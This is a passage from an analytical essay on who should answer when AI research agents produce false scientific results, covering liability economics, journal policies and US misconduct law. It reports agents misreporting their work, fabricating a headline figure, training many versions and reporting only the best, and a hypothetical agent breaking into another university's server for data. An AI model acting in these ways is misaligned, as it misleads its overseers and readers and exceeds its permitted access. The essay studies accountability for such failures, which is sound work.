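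When few false results come to light, negligence gives the stronger incentive, because an institution that traces its numbers saves its entire expected sanction of $2,000 instead of $1,200. The scientist's check would also save $2,000. That is still less than its $4,000 cost, but the check would pay for itself once detection reached 20 per cent, rather than 40.

However, a tribunal might not treat a missing check as careless. If the developer and the institution have done their part, the check costs twice as much as the harm it would prevent, so a reasonable scientist could skip it. Carelessness can also be hard to prove, because a tribunal can see whether a university kept logs but not how attentively someone read a table. Shavell concludes that strict liability can lead people to take the right amount of care even when courts can't observe that care, whereas negligence rules can't. If courts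 often misjudge how careful people have been, people may also take too much care to be safe.

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, pointed out that the two rules also differ in their effect on how often people do something risky. A careful driver still hits a pedestrian now and then. Under negligence, the driver owes nothing for this and so has no reason to drive less, whereas under strict liability each extra journey adds to what the driver can expect to pay.

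This matters for research agents because they make it easy to start another project. In the example, a project with both the fix and the tracing costs society $4,700. If the institution owes nothing once it has taken care, it pays only $700, so it would run a project that it values at $1,000. Strict liability with perfect detection would stop that project. But if only one false result in ten is discovered, strict liability raises the institution's cost to only $1,100, and it would still run too many projects.

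*Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* makes the same objection to the Hand formula, a test for negligence that weighs the cost of a precaution against the expected harm it would prevent. People who pass the test do not pay for the harm that remains, so they do too many things that carry a reasonable risk to others.

The people who rely on a paper can also take care. In the cell-imaging case, the group at the other university could have tested the method for a few days before spending eight months on it. Victims who can count on full compensation have no financial reason to take such care. Shavell therefore pairs strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence, under which careless victims receive nothing. If a journal published the code and data with a paper, it would be fairer to expect readers to try them first.

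### Parties who cannot pay

Lawyers call someone "judgment proof" if they cannot pay what a court orders. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of a person with $30,000 who may cause $100,000 of damage. This person will treat the liability as only $30,000, because they cannot lose more than they have. They will therefore take too little care, and may also do risky things they would avoid if they had to cover the full loss.

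In Shavell's model of strict liability, people with very little money take no care, and care rises with wealth. Negligence works better because people can escape liability by being careful, so they begin to take full care even when they own less than the harm they might cause. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, replies that Shavell treats care as effort, and that strict liability can produce more care than negligence if care costs money. Someone who would lose everything in an accident anyway gives up less by spending some of it on prevention. Shavell's model fits the scientist's check, which is mostly effort, better than the institution's tracing system, which costs money.

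Scientists' inability to pay severely limits what sanctioning them can achieve. If one false result in ten is discovered, the $4,000 check is worthwhile under strict liability only if the sanction exceeds $400,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × $400,000 = $4,000). Few academics could pay that. Losing a career might be just as bad for some, but a university is unlikely to dismiss a scientist over one misattributed number.

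Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, separate this problem from that of injurers who escape detection. Earlier writers had often treated the two as one. The distinction matters because a larger sanction can make up for poor detection but not for a lack of money. In the example, a sanction of $1 million would give a party the full incentive even if it expected to be caught only one time in ten, but a scientist or a small laboratory could not pay that much, while a large developer could.

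Insurance can help, but only in some circumstances. For Shavell's person with $30,000, full cover is poor value, since seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses they would never have borne. If they buy it anyway, its effect on care depends on what the insurer can observe. The insurer can charge less for safety equipment it can inspect, but not for careful habits it can't observe. It could easily confirm that a university runs a tracing system, but would struggle to find out whether the university's scientists read their drafts closely.

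Governments can require people to hold insurance or a minimum amount of assets before they do something risky. Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that such rules may shut out parties with few assets, even when it would be better to let them take part. For research agents, those parties might be small laboratories and independent researchers.

Governments can also require the precaution itself, for example by making laboratories keep execution logs. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations in choosing between such rules and liability: who knows more about the risk, whether the parties can pay, whether anyone is likely to sue them, and the administrative costs. The low detection rate for fabrication and the parties' limited funds both favour a direct rule, but a laboratory usually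 knows better than a regulator which checks suit its experiments.

### Dividing one loss among several parties

In the example, dividing the loss equally among the three parties costs more in total than making the institution answer alone, though an equal split may seem fairest if all three contributed to the false result. Each party would have an expected sanction of $667 per project. The developer still makes the fix, which costs $200 and saves it $333. The institution stops tracing, because tracing costs $500 and would now save it at most $400. The scientist doesn't check either. The total cost is $10,200.

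*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) explains why this happens. It discusses workers who share what they produce together, but the same reasoning applies to a shared loss. Border's *Moral hazard in teams* sets out the two key conditions: nobody can observe each member's contribution, only the team's total output, and the members' shares must add up to exactly that output.

A member who bears a share s of the loss will take a precaution only if it costs less than s times the harm it prevents. So members will take as much care as the loss warrants only if they each bear the full loss. If the shares add up to 100 per cent, at most one member can bear the full loss, and everyone else will take too little care.

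Holmstrom proposes dropping the condition that the shares add up and having someone outside the team administer the scheme. Suppose that each party in the example pays the full $100,000 when a false result comes to light. Once the developer has made the fix, the institution's expected sanction is $1,000, and tracing reduces it by $600 at a cost of $500. With tracing in place, the fix reduces the developer's expected sanction by $400 at a cost of $200. Both precautions are worthwhile, and the total cost falls to $4,700. The scientist does not check, because the remaining expected sanction is only $400.

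Each false result that somebody catches now costs the three parties $300,000, three times the harm. The extra $200,000 has to go to someone outside the team, such as the state, as a fine, because if the parties could get it back among themselves, they would again be dividing a fixed loss. Legal devices for sharing a loss differ in how close they come to making each party face all of it.

The remedy is less reliable when team members dislike risk. In *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, Rasmusen (1987) found that it does not generally lead them to make the right effort. A "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member when things go badly, can succeed in more situations than any other contract whose shares add up to the team's total output, but a university seems unlikely to sign one.

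A simpler option is to put one person in charge. *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame* (Li and Schnedler, 2024) examines when declaring one person responsible solves the free-rider problem (the temptation to leave the work to others). In the example, naming the institution brings the total cost to $8,500, which is lower than when the loss is divided equally, but naming the scientist brings it to $20,000, which is much higher.

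### Changing the detection rate

The comparisons so far assume that somebody catches one false result in ten, and they change considerably at other detection rates. The table gives the total cost per project under strict liability, with the sanction still at $100,000.

| Who answers | 1% caught | 3% | 7% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist only | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $14,000 |
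| Developer only | $20,000 | $10,200 | $10,200 | $10,200 | $10,200 | $10,200 |
| Institution only | $20,000 | $20,000 | $8,500 | $8,500 | $8,500 | $8,500 |
| Institution, able to buy the fix | $20,000 | $10,200 | $10,200 | $4,700 | $4,700 | $4,700 |
| A third each | $20,000 | $20,000 | $10,200 | $10,200 | $4,700 | $4,700 |
| Full sanction for each | $20,000 | $10,200 | $10,200 | $4,700 | $4,700 | $4,700 |

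At a detection rate of 1 per cent, nobody takes precautions, so it makes no difference who answers. The developer begins to act at 2 per cent, because its precaution costs little. The institution on its own begins at about 4 per cent and the scientist at 40 per cent. Once detection passes 25 per cent, dividing the loss equally works as well as any other arrangement, because a third of the sanction is then enough to make both the developer and the institution act.

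The $4,700 outcomes require a detection rate above about 8.3 per cent, so a rate of 10 per cent is only just high enough. At 7 per cent, an institution that can buy the fix does so but does not add tracing, which would cost $500 and save it only another $420. An institution that cannot buy the fix does the tracing instead and ends up with a lower total cost. So at low detection rates, the option to buy a cheap partial remedy can raise the total cost.

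A higher rate of false results affects these choices in the same way as better detection, giving the scientist more reason to check. If 80 per cent of projects produced a false result instead of 20 per cent, the scientist's check would break even with only one in ten false results detected.

The ranking also depends on whether the fix and the tracing remove different errors. The example assumes that each removes the same fraction of false results whether or not the other is used. If tracing caught everything that the fix prevented, the fix would add nothing, and the best possible outcome would be $8,500, with the institution acting alone. Calabresi's original idea would then be exactly right. Experiments that change one thing at a time can't show how much the two measures overlap.

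Good logs also help other people find false results, which contradicts another assumption, that precautions do not affect detection. Suppose tracing raised the detection rate from 10 to 20 per cent. The institution's expected sanction would then fall only from $2,000 to $1,600, and it would not spend $500 to save $400. Making the institution answer for false results could therefore discourage it from keeping the records that expose them, unless it also had to answer for missing records.

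The example leaves out legal costs as well. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. If each dollar of sanctions cost another dollar to collect, legal costs would add $400 per project if the institution answered alone (and could buy the fix), and $1,200 if all three parties paid in full. Since the two arrangements are otherwise equal, it would be better to make the institution answer alone, provided the developer is willing to sell the fix.

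### Work that nobody measures

Sanctions for false results compete with rewards for other things. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines why employers pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and workers would respond strongly to incentive pay. It attributes this to the fact that most jobs include several tasks, and a reward for one draws effort away from the others. If an employer can count what a worker makes but cannot judge its quality, paying per item will lead the worker to make more items of lower quality. A fixed wage gives the worker less reason to neglect quality.

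Science has a similar problem because a university can easily count a scientist's papers but seldom finds out how many are correct. Suppose the full manual check takes a week, and the scientist could use that week to produce another paper with an agent. If the university pays a $2,000 bonus per paper, the real cost of the check rises from $4,000 to $6,000. The chance of detection would then have to reach 60 per cent, instead of 40, before the scientist would do the check. Research agents make this worse by increasing the number of papers a scientist can produce in the time a check takes.

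The university could weaken the reward for the number of papers, which is the equivalent of paying a fixed wage. Or it could measure accuracy directly, for example by auditing a random sample of papers against their logs. Auditing also raises the detection rate, but the auditors have to check the actual numbers. If they only confirm that each paper comes with logs, scientists will supply the logs but have no more reason to read them than before.

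### Weak rules for users only

One party's precautions can also affect how much another party does. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that builds a general AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The developer first brings the system to some level of safety, and the specialist can then raise it. They share the revenue, which rises with the final safety level, and each party's cost is the square of the improvement it makes. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for either party or both.

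Suppose the developer and the specialist split the revenue equally. Without any rule, the developer brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.50. Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.49, slightly less than it already did, and requires nothing of the developer. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 however little the developer does, so it can do nothing and still collect half the revenue. Safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49. By the model's formulas, the developer's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, while the specialist's falls from 0.1875 to about 0.005.

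In this case, safety drops only slightly, while the shift in who does the work is much larger. Laufer and colleagues also let the two parties bargain over the revenue. The developer then does nearly as much as before but takes about 88 per cent of the revenue, which leaves the specialist with no profit, and safety is again 0.49. They prove that, with costs of this form, some weak rule on the specialist alone will backfire however the two split the revenue, as long as each gets some of it. A wider range of rules backfires when the developer has the larger share. A rule does not backfire if it requires at least as much safety as the parties would have provided without it.

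Rules for both parties can do much better. When the regulator requires the developer to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist to reach 1, safety doubles from its original 0.50, and each party's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. A mutual promise would not have achieved this without a rule to make it binding, because the specialist would have gained by doing less than it had agreed once the developer had invested.

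For research agents, the nearest equivalent of a weak rule on the specialist would be a journal requiring every laboratory to do a minimal check on numbers written by an agent. A developer could then decide that honesty was the laboratories' job and spend less on training for it. However, universities do not sell a finished product as the specialist does, and the model assumes that everyone can see how safe the product is and that nobody breaks the rule. It also requires a developer that was already investing in honesty because its customers would pay for it. If laboratories can't tell an honest agent from a dishonest one, the developer may have had little spending to cut.

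## What happens when the supervising scientist answers for everything?

Laufer and colleagues modelled a regulator that imposes requirements on the party adapting an AI system but not on the system's developer. Scientific publishing has a similar rule. Authors may use AI tools but must answer for whatever the tools produce, and the rule places no obligations on the company that trained the model.

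In the hypothetical example of the three precautions, a scientist who was solely accountable found a full manual check too expensive and signed without one. The real rule may work better because it also relies on professional duty and the fear of a misconduct finding. Its effect depends on what it requires scientists to do and how likely careless scientists are to face consequences.

### The rule in force

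The best-known version comes from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which has more than 4,500 member journals, according to *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research*. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* tells journals not to list AI tools as authors. A tool cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality, so the committee holds humans responsible for any submitted material that involved AI. They should review and edit the output carefully, be able to state that the paper contains no plagiarism, and describe their use of AI in both the cover letter and the paper. An author who hides AI use may have to correct the paper, and in some circumstances a journal may treat the omission as misconduct.

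The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals and publishers, took the same position in 2023. It holds authors fully responsible for their manuscript, including the parts an AI tool wrote, and liable for any breach of publication ethics. The preprint server arXiv has told authors since 2023 that each of them is fully responsible for the whole paper, whatever tools they used. The International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main machine-learning conferences, required authors submitting to its 2026 meeting to disclose their use of language models and to answer for the result. It warned that it could reject papers that broke these rules without review.

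Universities also mostly pass the responsibility down. In *Generative artificial intelligence for academic research*, Ganguly, Johri and colleagues (2025) found that the guidance US universities give their researchers generally leaves compliance to the individual researcher, who is accountable for any lapse.

ICMJE's only standard for how much review is enough is that it be done "carefully." The supervising scientist in the running case, who read the draft and signed, could therefore plausibly claim to have followed the rule.

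### The case for one answerable person

Resnik and colleagues defend the rule by attaching three duties to authorship. The first is to oversee the agent as if it were a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher, which means staying involved throughout the project, expecting mistakes and giving critical feedback. The second is to disclose the agent's name, model and version and what it did, so that readers can judge the work and investigators have a record to start from. The third is to be accountable after publication by answering questions, sharing data and code, correcting or retracting the paper if necessary, and responding to any allegation of misconduct.

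Resnik and colleagues defend close supervision against the complaint that it defeats the purpose of a machine that works alone. They argue that efficiency should not come at the expense of rigour and reproducibility, and that close supervision makes sense while the technology is so new. They also recommend that people do more of the work from the beginning, so that at least one human contributes enough to count as an author. If it is too late for that, someone could still audit the data or repeat an experiment.

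Under this rule, a reader who cannot reproduce the 94.1 knows whom to write to, and the journal can print a correction without waiting for anyone to settle a dispute between a laboratory and a software company. It also seems fair for the scientist to answer for the result, having chosen to use an agent and decided what to ask of it, because the scientist will take the credit for the paper.

A 2025 case at the University of Hong Kong shows the rule working this way. A doctoral student's paper on fertility in Hong Kong cited works that did not exist, because the student had used an AI tool on the reference list without checking the result. The senior author, a professor, had not used the tool but apologised publicly and accepted responsibility as corresponding author. The university opened an investigation. The journal and its readers could turn to the professor without first having to prove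 who was at fault.

However, the argument that the scientist should answer for everything has a gap. Resnik and colleagues reason that someone must answer for a serious problem and the agent can't, so the humans using it must. But people also run the university and the company that built the model, and some of them could have prevented the error. Resnik and colleagues acknowledge that nobody usually holds a principal investigator (the scientist who leads a funded project) fully responsible for misdeeds by students or staff. They justify a stricter rule for agents by arguing that otherwise nobody would answer, which is true only if nobody holds the university or the company responsible.

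The argument supports the claim that the signer owes readers a correction and an explanation much better than it supports punishing the signer. A finding of misconduct requires fault, and a professor can retract a paper without having done anything wrong.

### What US misconduct law requires

The main US rules for biomedical research are in Title 42, Part 93 of the Code of Federal Regulations (42 CFR Part 93). They apply to research that the Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH), has funded or been asked to fund. Institutions investigate allegations, and the Office of Research Integrity, part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), oversees their investigations.

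To find someone guilty of misconduct, an institution must show that fabrication, falsification or plagiarism occurred and was a significant departure from the accepted practices of the relevant research community. It must also show that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. It must prove each point by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the point is more likely true than not. Honest error doesn't count as misconduct.

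The regulation did not define the three states of mind until HHS revised it in 2024. It now defines recklessness as proposing, performing or reviewing research, or reporting results, "with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism". Under the Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on State of Mind* (2026), released in May, an institution needs evidence that the person did or reported the research, knew of such a risk and was indifferent to it. A departure from accepted practice does not prove recklessness by itself. Nor is it enough that the person should have taken more care, unless they knew there was a risk "under the particular circumstances". The guidance is not binding, and the regulation prevails if the two conflict, but university committees are likely to follow it.

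An agent can therefore fabricate a result and a careless scientist can publish it without anyone committing misconduct, because the agent has no state of mind that the law recognises and the scientist did not know of the risk. In the running case, the outcome would depend almost entirely on what the scientist knew. The table assumes that signing without a check was a significant departure from accepted practice.

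| What the scientist knew and did | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| Saw that 94.1 came from the easier images and left it in | Knowing falsification |
| Had caught this agent swapping figures in an earlier draft, and signed without looking | Recklessness |
| Had read that agents often report wrong numbers, had no trouble with this one, and signed without looking | Disputed |
| Had never heard of the problem and signed without looking | Carelessness, but no misconduct |
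| Compared the paper with the results file and misread a row | Honest error |

The case in the third row will probably become the most common, as more scientists hear about agents' failures in general without seeing a failure in their own laboratory.

### Is the risk "known"?

Resnik and Hosseini (2026), in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, argue that a researcher who uses an AI tool without checking its output is indifferent to a known risk, because these tools are well known to invent facts and references. They compare such a researcher to a reckless driver who doesn't care about the danger to others.

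A paper in one ethics journal had 19 non-existent references out of 29, and a paper in another journal had 12 out of 14. When researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o produce 176 citations on mental health, about one in five was invented. Courts have also fined lawyers for filing briefs that cited non-existent cases.

Research agents have a comparable record. Six of the agents tested in *Into the Unknown* never passed its integrity check. A scientist who had read those results, used one of the six and signed the agent's paper without checking it would struggle to deny knowing of the risk.

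But the scientist under investigation may not have known about a risk that is familiar to the field. Under the Office's guidance, the test is what that scientist knew, and a biologist who licenses an agent through the university may never have looked at a machine-learning benchmark. Failure rates also vary widely between models. A scientist who chose an agent because it did best on integrity has taken the risk seriously, even if they then read the draft too quickly.

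Every laboratory head knows that human students and colleagues sometimes fabricate data. If that general knowledge were enough, any supervisor who left even one result unchecked would be taking a known risk. The words "under the particular circumstances" seem intended to prevent such a broad reading. They refer to warning signs in the case at hand, such as an earlier false number from the same agent, a result that looks too good or a gap in the logs.

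Published failure rates alone probably do not make the risk "known" in the required sense, but they could if there were also evidence that the scientist had read them and that they applied to the agent in question. This weakens the rule as a means of prevention, because a scientist who avoids reading about agents has a better defence than one who keeps up with the evidence. Universities could cheaply remove much of that advantage by showing users an agent's measured failure rate before each project, which would make it hard to plead ignorance.

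A scientist who knows the risk can be held responsible only if they were also indifferent to it, and a modest effort to check the work may be enough to rebut that charge. Suppose a paper contains sixty numbers, one of them false, and the scientist traces ten chosen at random. Tracing them is a good defense against an accusation of indifference, but five times out of six it will miss the false number and the paper will go out with the error.

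### The Kreipke decision

An earlier case suggests that a supervisor can be guilty of misconduct for failing to detect someone else's false data. Christian Kreipke studied brain injuries at Wayne State University. In 2016 the Office charged him with using falsely labelled images and graphs 64 times in grant applications, articles, posters and a book. He contested the charges before an administrative law judge at HHS, who decided the case in May 2018.

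The judge found that the Office had not proved that Kreipke mislabelled any of the images or knew that the labels were false. The files came from laboratory computers that all the staff could use. But the judge still concluded that he had recklessly caused or permitted 23 instances of misconduct, and recommended barring him from federal funding for five years rather than the ten the Office had asked for. The ban began in July 2018, according to the Office of Research Integrity's *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2018).

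Goldstein (2018), a lawyer who defends scientists in misconduct cases, writes in *Are you liable for misconduct by scientific collaborators?* that assuming others did their work reliably and reported it truthfully was no defence. One witness said he would accept data without question from a laboratory whose head he had known for 25 or 30 years. The judge accepted that such trust was common but did not think it excused anyone. Being named on a paper does not automatically make someone liable, but a principal investigator or first author is presumably responsible for its content.

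The decision appears to fit the running case closely if an agent takes the place of the laboratory staff. Using the false number without proper care was enough to make the scientist guilty, even if the scientist had not written it or known it was false.

There are good reasons to doubt that the decision reaches so far today. It concerned 23 instances, and a committee can infer indifference more easily from such a pattern than from a single wrong number. The judge also did not have the definitions that HHS added in 2024. Relying on dictionaries, he first described recklessness as acting without proper caution "despite a known risk for harm". But the test he then set out for the case dropped the word "known" and referred only to "the risk" that the materials were false.

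The Office has changed its position in favour of the accused. In the Kreipke case, it argued that someone is reckless if they knew *or should have known* of an increased risk. Under its 2026 guidance, a committee cannot establish recklessness by showing only that a scientist should have known. Goldstein sensibly warned in 2018 that a scientist who fails to validate data may be personally liable, but that conclusion now applies only if the scientist knew of a risk.

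HCCA's *Citing Process Issues, Researcher in Precedent-Setting ‘Reckless’ Case Appeals Debarment* reports that Kreipke appealed the decision, arguing that the penalty was excessive and that he had no proper chance to contest it. A former deputy at the Office found the ruling disappointing and troubling.

### The 2026 guidance on AI

Federal agencies have largely closed off another possible defence, that the agent fabricated the research and the scientist did not. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic research outside medicine, now defines misconduct to include fabrication "through the use or assistance of other persons, entities, or tools", and it names AI-based tools. The Kreipke decision has the same effect, because the Office had to prove only that he used the false images in his reports and grant applications. But attributing the agent's act to the scientist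 doesn't show what the scientist knew, so the gap over carelessness remains.

NIH quotes the NSF wording in reminders it published with the Office's staff in May 2026. The reminders list uses of AI that may amount to misconduct, such as generating data with AI and claiming to have obtained it another way, or having AI tools, "including agents", write an entire paper that may contain incorrect or misleading information. NIH asks researchers to review and confirm what the tools produce, but keeps the existing standard, under which a researcher commits misconduct by using AI intentionally, knowingly or recklessly in a way that departs from accepted practice.

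The reminders may matter most as evidence, because an NIH-funded scientist who received them would find it harder to say that nobody had mentioned the risk. But the reminders describe the risk in general terms, while the guidance on state of mind focuses on knowledge of the particular circumstances.

In August, the Office followed with guidance on generative AI. *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI’s New AI Guidance*, an analysis by the consulting firm Ankura, explains that the guidance leaves the legal standard unchanged. Disclosing the use of AI can help a scientist's defence but does not rule out a finding. Investigators may use AI-detection software for leads, but not as the only basis for a finding. An invented reference counts as fabrication only if the references are the data, as they might be in a literature review. This matches Resnik and Hosseini's view and means that many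 invented references will never lead to a finding.

The August guidance also leaves open what counts as accepted practice in using agents, which could further weaken the rule. A finding requires a *significant departure* from accepted practice. If most people in a field start to sign agents' papers without tracing the numbers, a scientist who does the same may not have departed from it. Kreipke argued in his case that the standard should be practice at his own university. The judge started instead from the whole community that seeks Public Health Service grants, whose accepted practices must be consistent with protecting the integrity of the research. On that approach, signing without tracing the numbers would not become accepted practice just because it was common.

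Written policies could help settle the question. The Office of Research Integrity does not require institutions to adopt rules on generative AI, but it notes that such rules may help committees decide cases and that funders' policies may inform what a research community accepts. If a university required its authors to trace every main result to the run that produced it, a scientist who ignored the rule would be easier to fault. The committee would still have to prove that the scientist knew of the risk.

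### How few findings there are

Few scientists face a federal finding of misconduct. The Scientist's *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025* (2025) reports that the Office usually makes about ten findings a year, for a research portfolio worth tens of billions of dollars. With two weeks of 2025 left, it had published two, the fewest since at least 2006, compared with three in 2021. Findings based on recklessness alone are rarer still, and Resnik and Hosseini know of only a few.

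Agents could produce suspect papers far faster than this. If each of the 114 failed papers from *Into the Unknown* led to a case, the Office would need more than eleven years to decide them at its usual pace. Most of those failures would not qualify as misconduct, but someone would have to examine them all to find out which ones did. Resnik and Hosseini respond to a similar worry about invented references by saying that they do not want universities to search old papers for offenders. They hope the possibility of a misconduct finding will make researchers more careful.

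This hope looks optimistic under the precaution formula. In the invented example, if one false result in a thousand led to a finding, that finding would have to cost the scientist $40 million for the $4,000 manual check to pay for itself.

The number of federal findings understates the threat. Universities can punish people under their own rules, and many of the Office's cases end without a published finding. An investigation can also be a severe penalty in itself. In the Kreipke case, the university dismissed the scientist more than six years before the federal ban began, and Goldstein describes years of hearings and legal fees. But very few people face this threat, and often only after someone inside the laboratory complains. A former graduate student made the original complaint against Kreipke, but no student is watching when an agent works alone overnight.

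### The moral crumple zone

The rule is weak if scientists rarely face a penalty, and it may be unfair to those who do. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gave this unfairness a name in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator of a highly automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her cases is the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic and handed control to pilots who had little recent practice in flying by hand at that altitude, and much of the blame fell on them.

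The supervising scientist is in a similar position. The developer and the university made choices that affected the result before the scientist saw a draft. Problems are also hard to spot in the draft alone: without logs, Luo and colleagues' AI auditor did barely better than chance at detecting them. But if an error comes to light, the scientist answers for it because their name is on the paper.

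The Kreipke case suggests that this can happen in laboratories without any AI. The senior scientist who had run the laboratory was listed as principal investigator or first author on some of the disputed work. He declined to be interviewed, and the university did not investigate him. The judge at HHS called the university's explanation for not investigating him neither reasonable nor credible, but could rule only on the charges against Kreipke.

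Defenders of the rule can reasonably reply that nobody has to sign. Unlike the pilots of flight 447, who had minutes to act and could not withdraw, a scientist can wait a week, ask for the logs, remove the result or abandon the paper. On Pennock's view of signing, a scientist who can't tell whether a paper fairly represents its evidence should not sign it. If enough scientists refused, universities would also have a reason to give them the records they need.

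This reply works well for the figure of 94.1 per cent. Checking it against the results file takes a few minutes and no knowledge of how the model works, so a scientist with access to the file had real control over the outcome. The reply works less well for selective reporting. To discover that an agent trained thirty versions and reported only the best one, the scientist may need logs that the university never kept. The scientist can still refuse to sign, but might not know there is a reason to.

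It also assumes that scientists can refuse to sign without harming their careers. A tenured professor can let a paper go, but a postdoctoral researcher whose contract ends in the spring may have a supervisor who wants the paper out and competitors who sign whatever their agents produce. By refusing, the researcher loses a career opportunity and changes nothing at the university. Because scientists are free not to sign, it is fair to hold them responsible for checks they could have done, but that freedom does not make them the right people to answer for missing records or a badly trained model.

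### An objective standard of care

Much of the difficulty comes from asking what the scientist knew. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), by the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, offers an alternative. Many legal rules depend on intention, which AI systems do not have, so Ayres and Balkin propose judging the people and companies that design, deploy and use these systems by objective standards, such as whether they took reasonable care. They also argue that using an AI agent in place of a human one should not reduce anyone's duty of care.

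In the running case, a committee would then ask whether a reasonable scientist would have compared the main result with its source before signing. It would not matter whether this scientist had read about the failures of agents, so scientists would gain nothing by avoiding the subject. The standard could also adapt to the circumstances, because a reasonable scientist would take more care with an agent that has never passed an integrity check than with one that usually passes.

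Reasonable care need not mean checking everything. In the invented example, a full manual check was often not worth its cost, so a tribunal might excuse a scientist for skipping it. But suppose that checking only the main result takes an hour that costs $100, and that a false result does $100,000 of harm. The check is then worth doing if it lowers the chance of a false result by more than 0.1 percentage points, and a scientist who skipped it would have a hard time defending the decision.

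The main objection is that misconduct, a serious accusation that now means dishonesty or indifference, would come to cover ordinary carelessness. The Kreipke judge, applying the earlier version of the regulation, thought it required more than ordinary negligence. Scientists might also hesitate to report errors in their own papers if doing so meant admitting negligence.

A sensible compromise would be to apply the objective standard to milder consequences and require recklessness for a misconduct finding. A journal could require a careless author to supply logs with the next few submissions, or a funder could ask for its money back, without accusing anyone of fraud. Prompt self-correction could count in the author's favour. Resnik and colleagues believe that using AI for research without reviewing its output is reckless, but they concede that charging a scientist over an agent's fabrication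 would be unprecedented. They ask for guidance on the difference between reckless and negligent use.

Somebody would have to write the standard before cases arise. Spector-Bagdady argues for this in *The Need for Prospective Integrity Standards for the Use of Generative AI*, partly because generative AI may lead to more *unintentional* fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. A short standard might require authors to trace each main result to the run that produced it, find out how many runs the agent made, and say so if they could not do either. Explaining why the checks are necessary would also help under the present law, because a scientist who had read the standard and skipped the checks could no longer claim to be unaware of the risk.

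## What happens when the institution running the agent answers?

A scientist cannot trace a number through logs that the university has deleted. The university also chose the AI agent and decides how many papers a scientist needs for promotion. The law has long made organizations pay for what others do in their service. *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman, 1998) defines vicarious liability as the strict liability of a principal for the misconduct of an agent. The principal is usually an employer and the agent an employee, and the employer owes compensation even if it was not careless itself.

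### Why employers pay for employees' wrongs

*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) gives three reasons to hold a firm liable for its employees' wrongs. Many employees could not pay a penalty large enough to make up for a low chance of being caught. The state also finds it expensive to identify and punish the right person, and the firm can often do this for less. Finally, some people do not respond to threats as a rational person would. If all employees were solvent and rational, the law could make each of them bear the full cost of their own wrongs and leave the firm out of it.

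An AI agent has all three problems in an extreme form, and the supervising scientist has at least the first.

In *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (1984), the legal economist Alan Sykes worked out when it is better to hold the firm liable than the employee. If employees can pay in full and can bargain easily with their employer, the choice hardly matters. A scientist who personally faced an expected sanction of $2,000 per project would ask for higher pay or a promise of reimbursement, so the university would bear the cost anyway. If the scientist can't pay in full, part of the loss stays with the victim, and neither the scientist nor the university has enough reason to prevent it. Making the university liable then works better, provided it can influence how the work is done. The university can influence whether the numbers are checked automatically, but it has much less influence over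 how attentively a professor reads a draft.

### Can a research agent act on an institution's behalf?

An employer is liable only for wrongs within the scope of the employee's job, which US courts interpret broadly. Arlen and Kraakman point out that a company can be liable for crimes by clerks and truck drivers, even if they broke company policy or disobeyed direct instructions. In 1972 a federal court upheld Hilton Hotels' conviction for an antitrust offence although the employee involved had acted against instructions. If an offence requires a particular state of mind, the employee must usually also have meant to benefit the firm, but this requirement is easy to meet. *Caring About Corporate Due Care* (2020) cites a 1998 decision in which the court held that inferring some potential benefit was enough, even where the conduct substantially harmed the company.

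The false 94.1 per cent would easily meet the first requirement, because the agent was writing up an experiment that the laboratory had assigned to it. Under the reasoning in the Hilton case, a standing instruction to report only traceable numbers would not protect the university from liability.

The harder problem is that an employer is vicariously liable only if the employee has committed a wrong. An agent cannot intend to deceive in the sense the law requires, which rules out fraud. Carelessness fits better, because a human research assistant who copied the score from the wrong test would probably count as careless, and the objective standards that Ayres and Balkin propose would allow a court to treat the agent's conduct the same way.

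An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot be an employee. A court that kept to existing categories would probably treat it as a tool, like a badly calibrated microscope, and apply a negligence rule, asking whether the university had been careless in choosing or checking it. Vicarious liability for AI agents would therefore need new legislation or a court willing to go beyond those categories.

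Sykes has suggested a test that doesn't depend on intentions. As Arlen and Kraakman describe it, an enterprise fully causes a harm if closing it would reduce the chance of that harm to zero, and partly causes the harm if closing it would only make the harm less likely. Without the laboratory, nobody would have published the 94.1, so by this test the laboratory fully caused the error. The test would also cover an agent that broke into another university's server to get data for its project, even though no job description would include doing that. It is less helpful when several institutions work together. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* expects tasks to pass between people and agents at different institutions, and closing any one of those institutions might have prevented the harm.

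### What the institution can change

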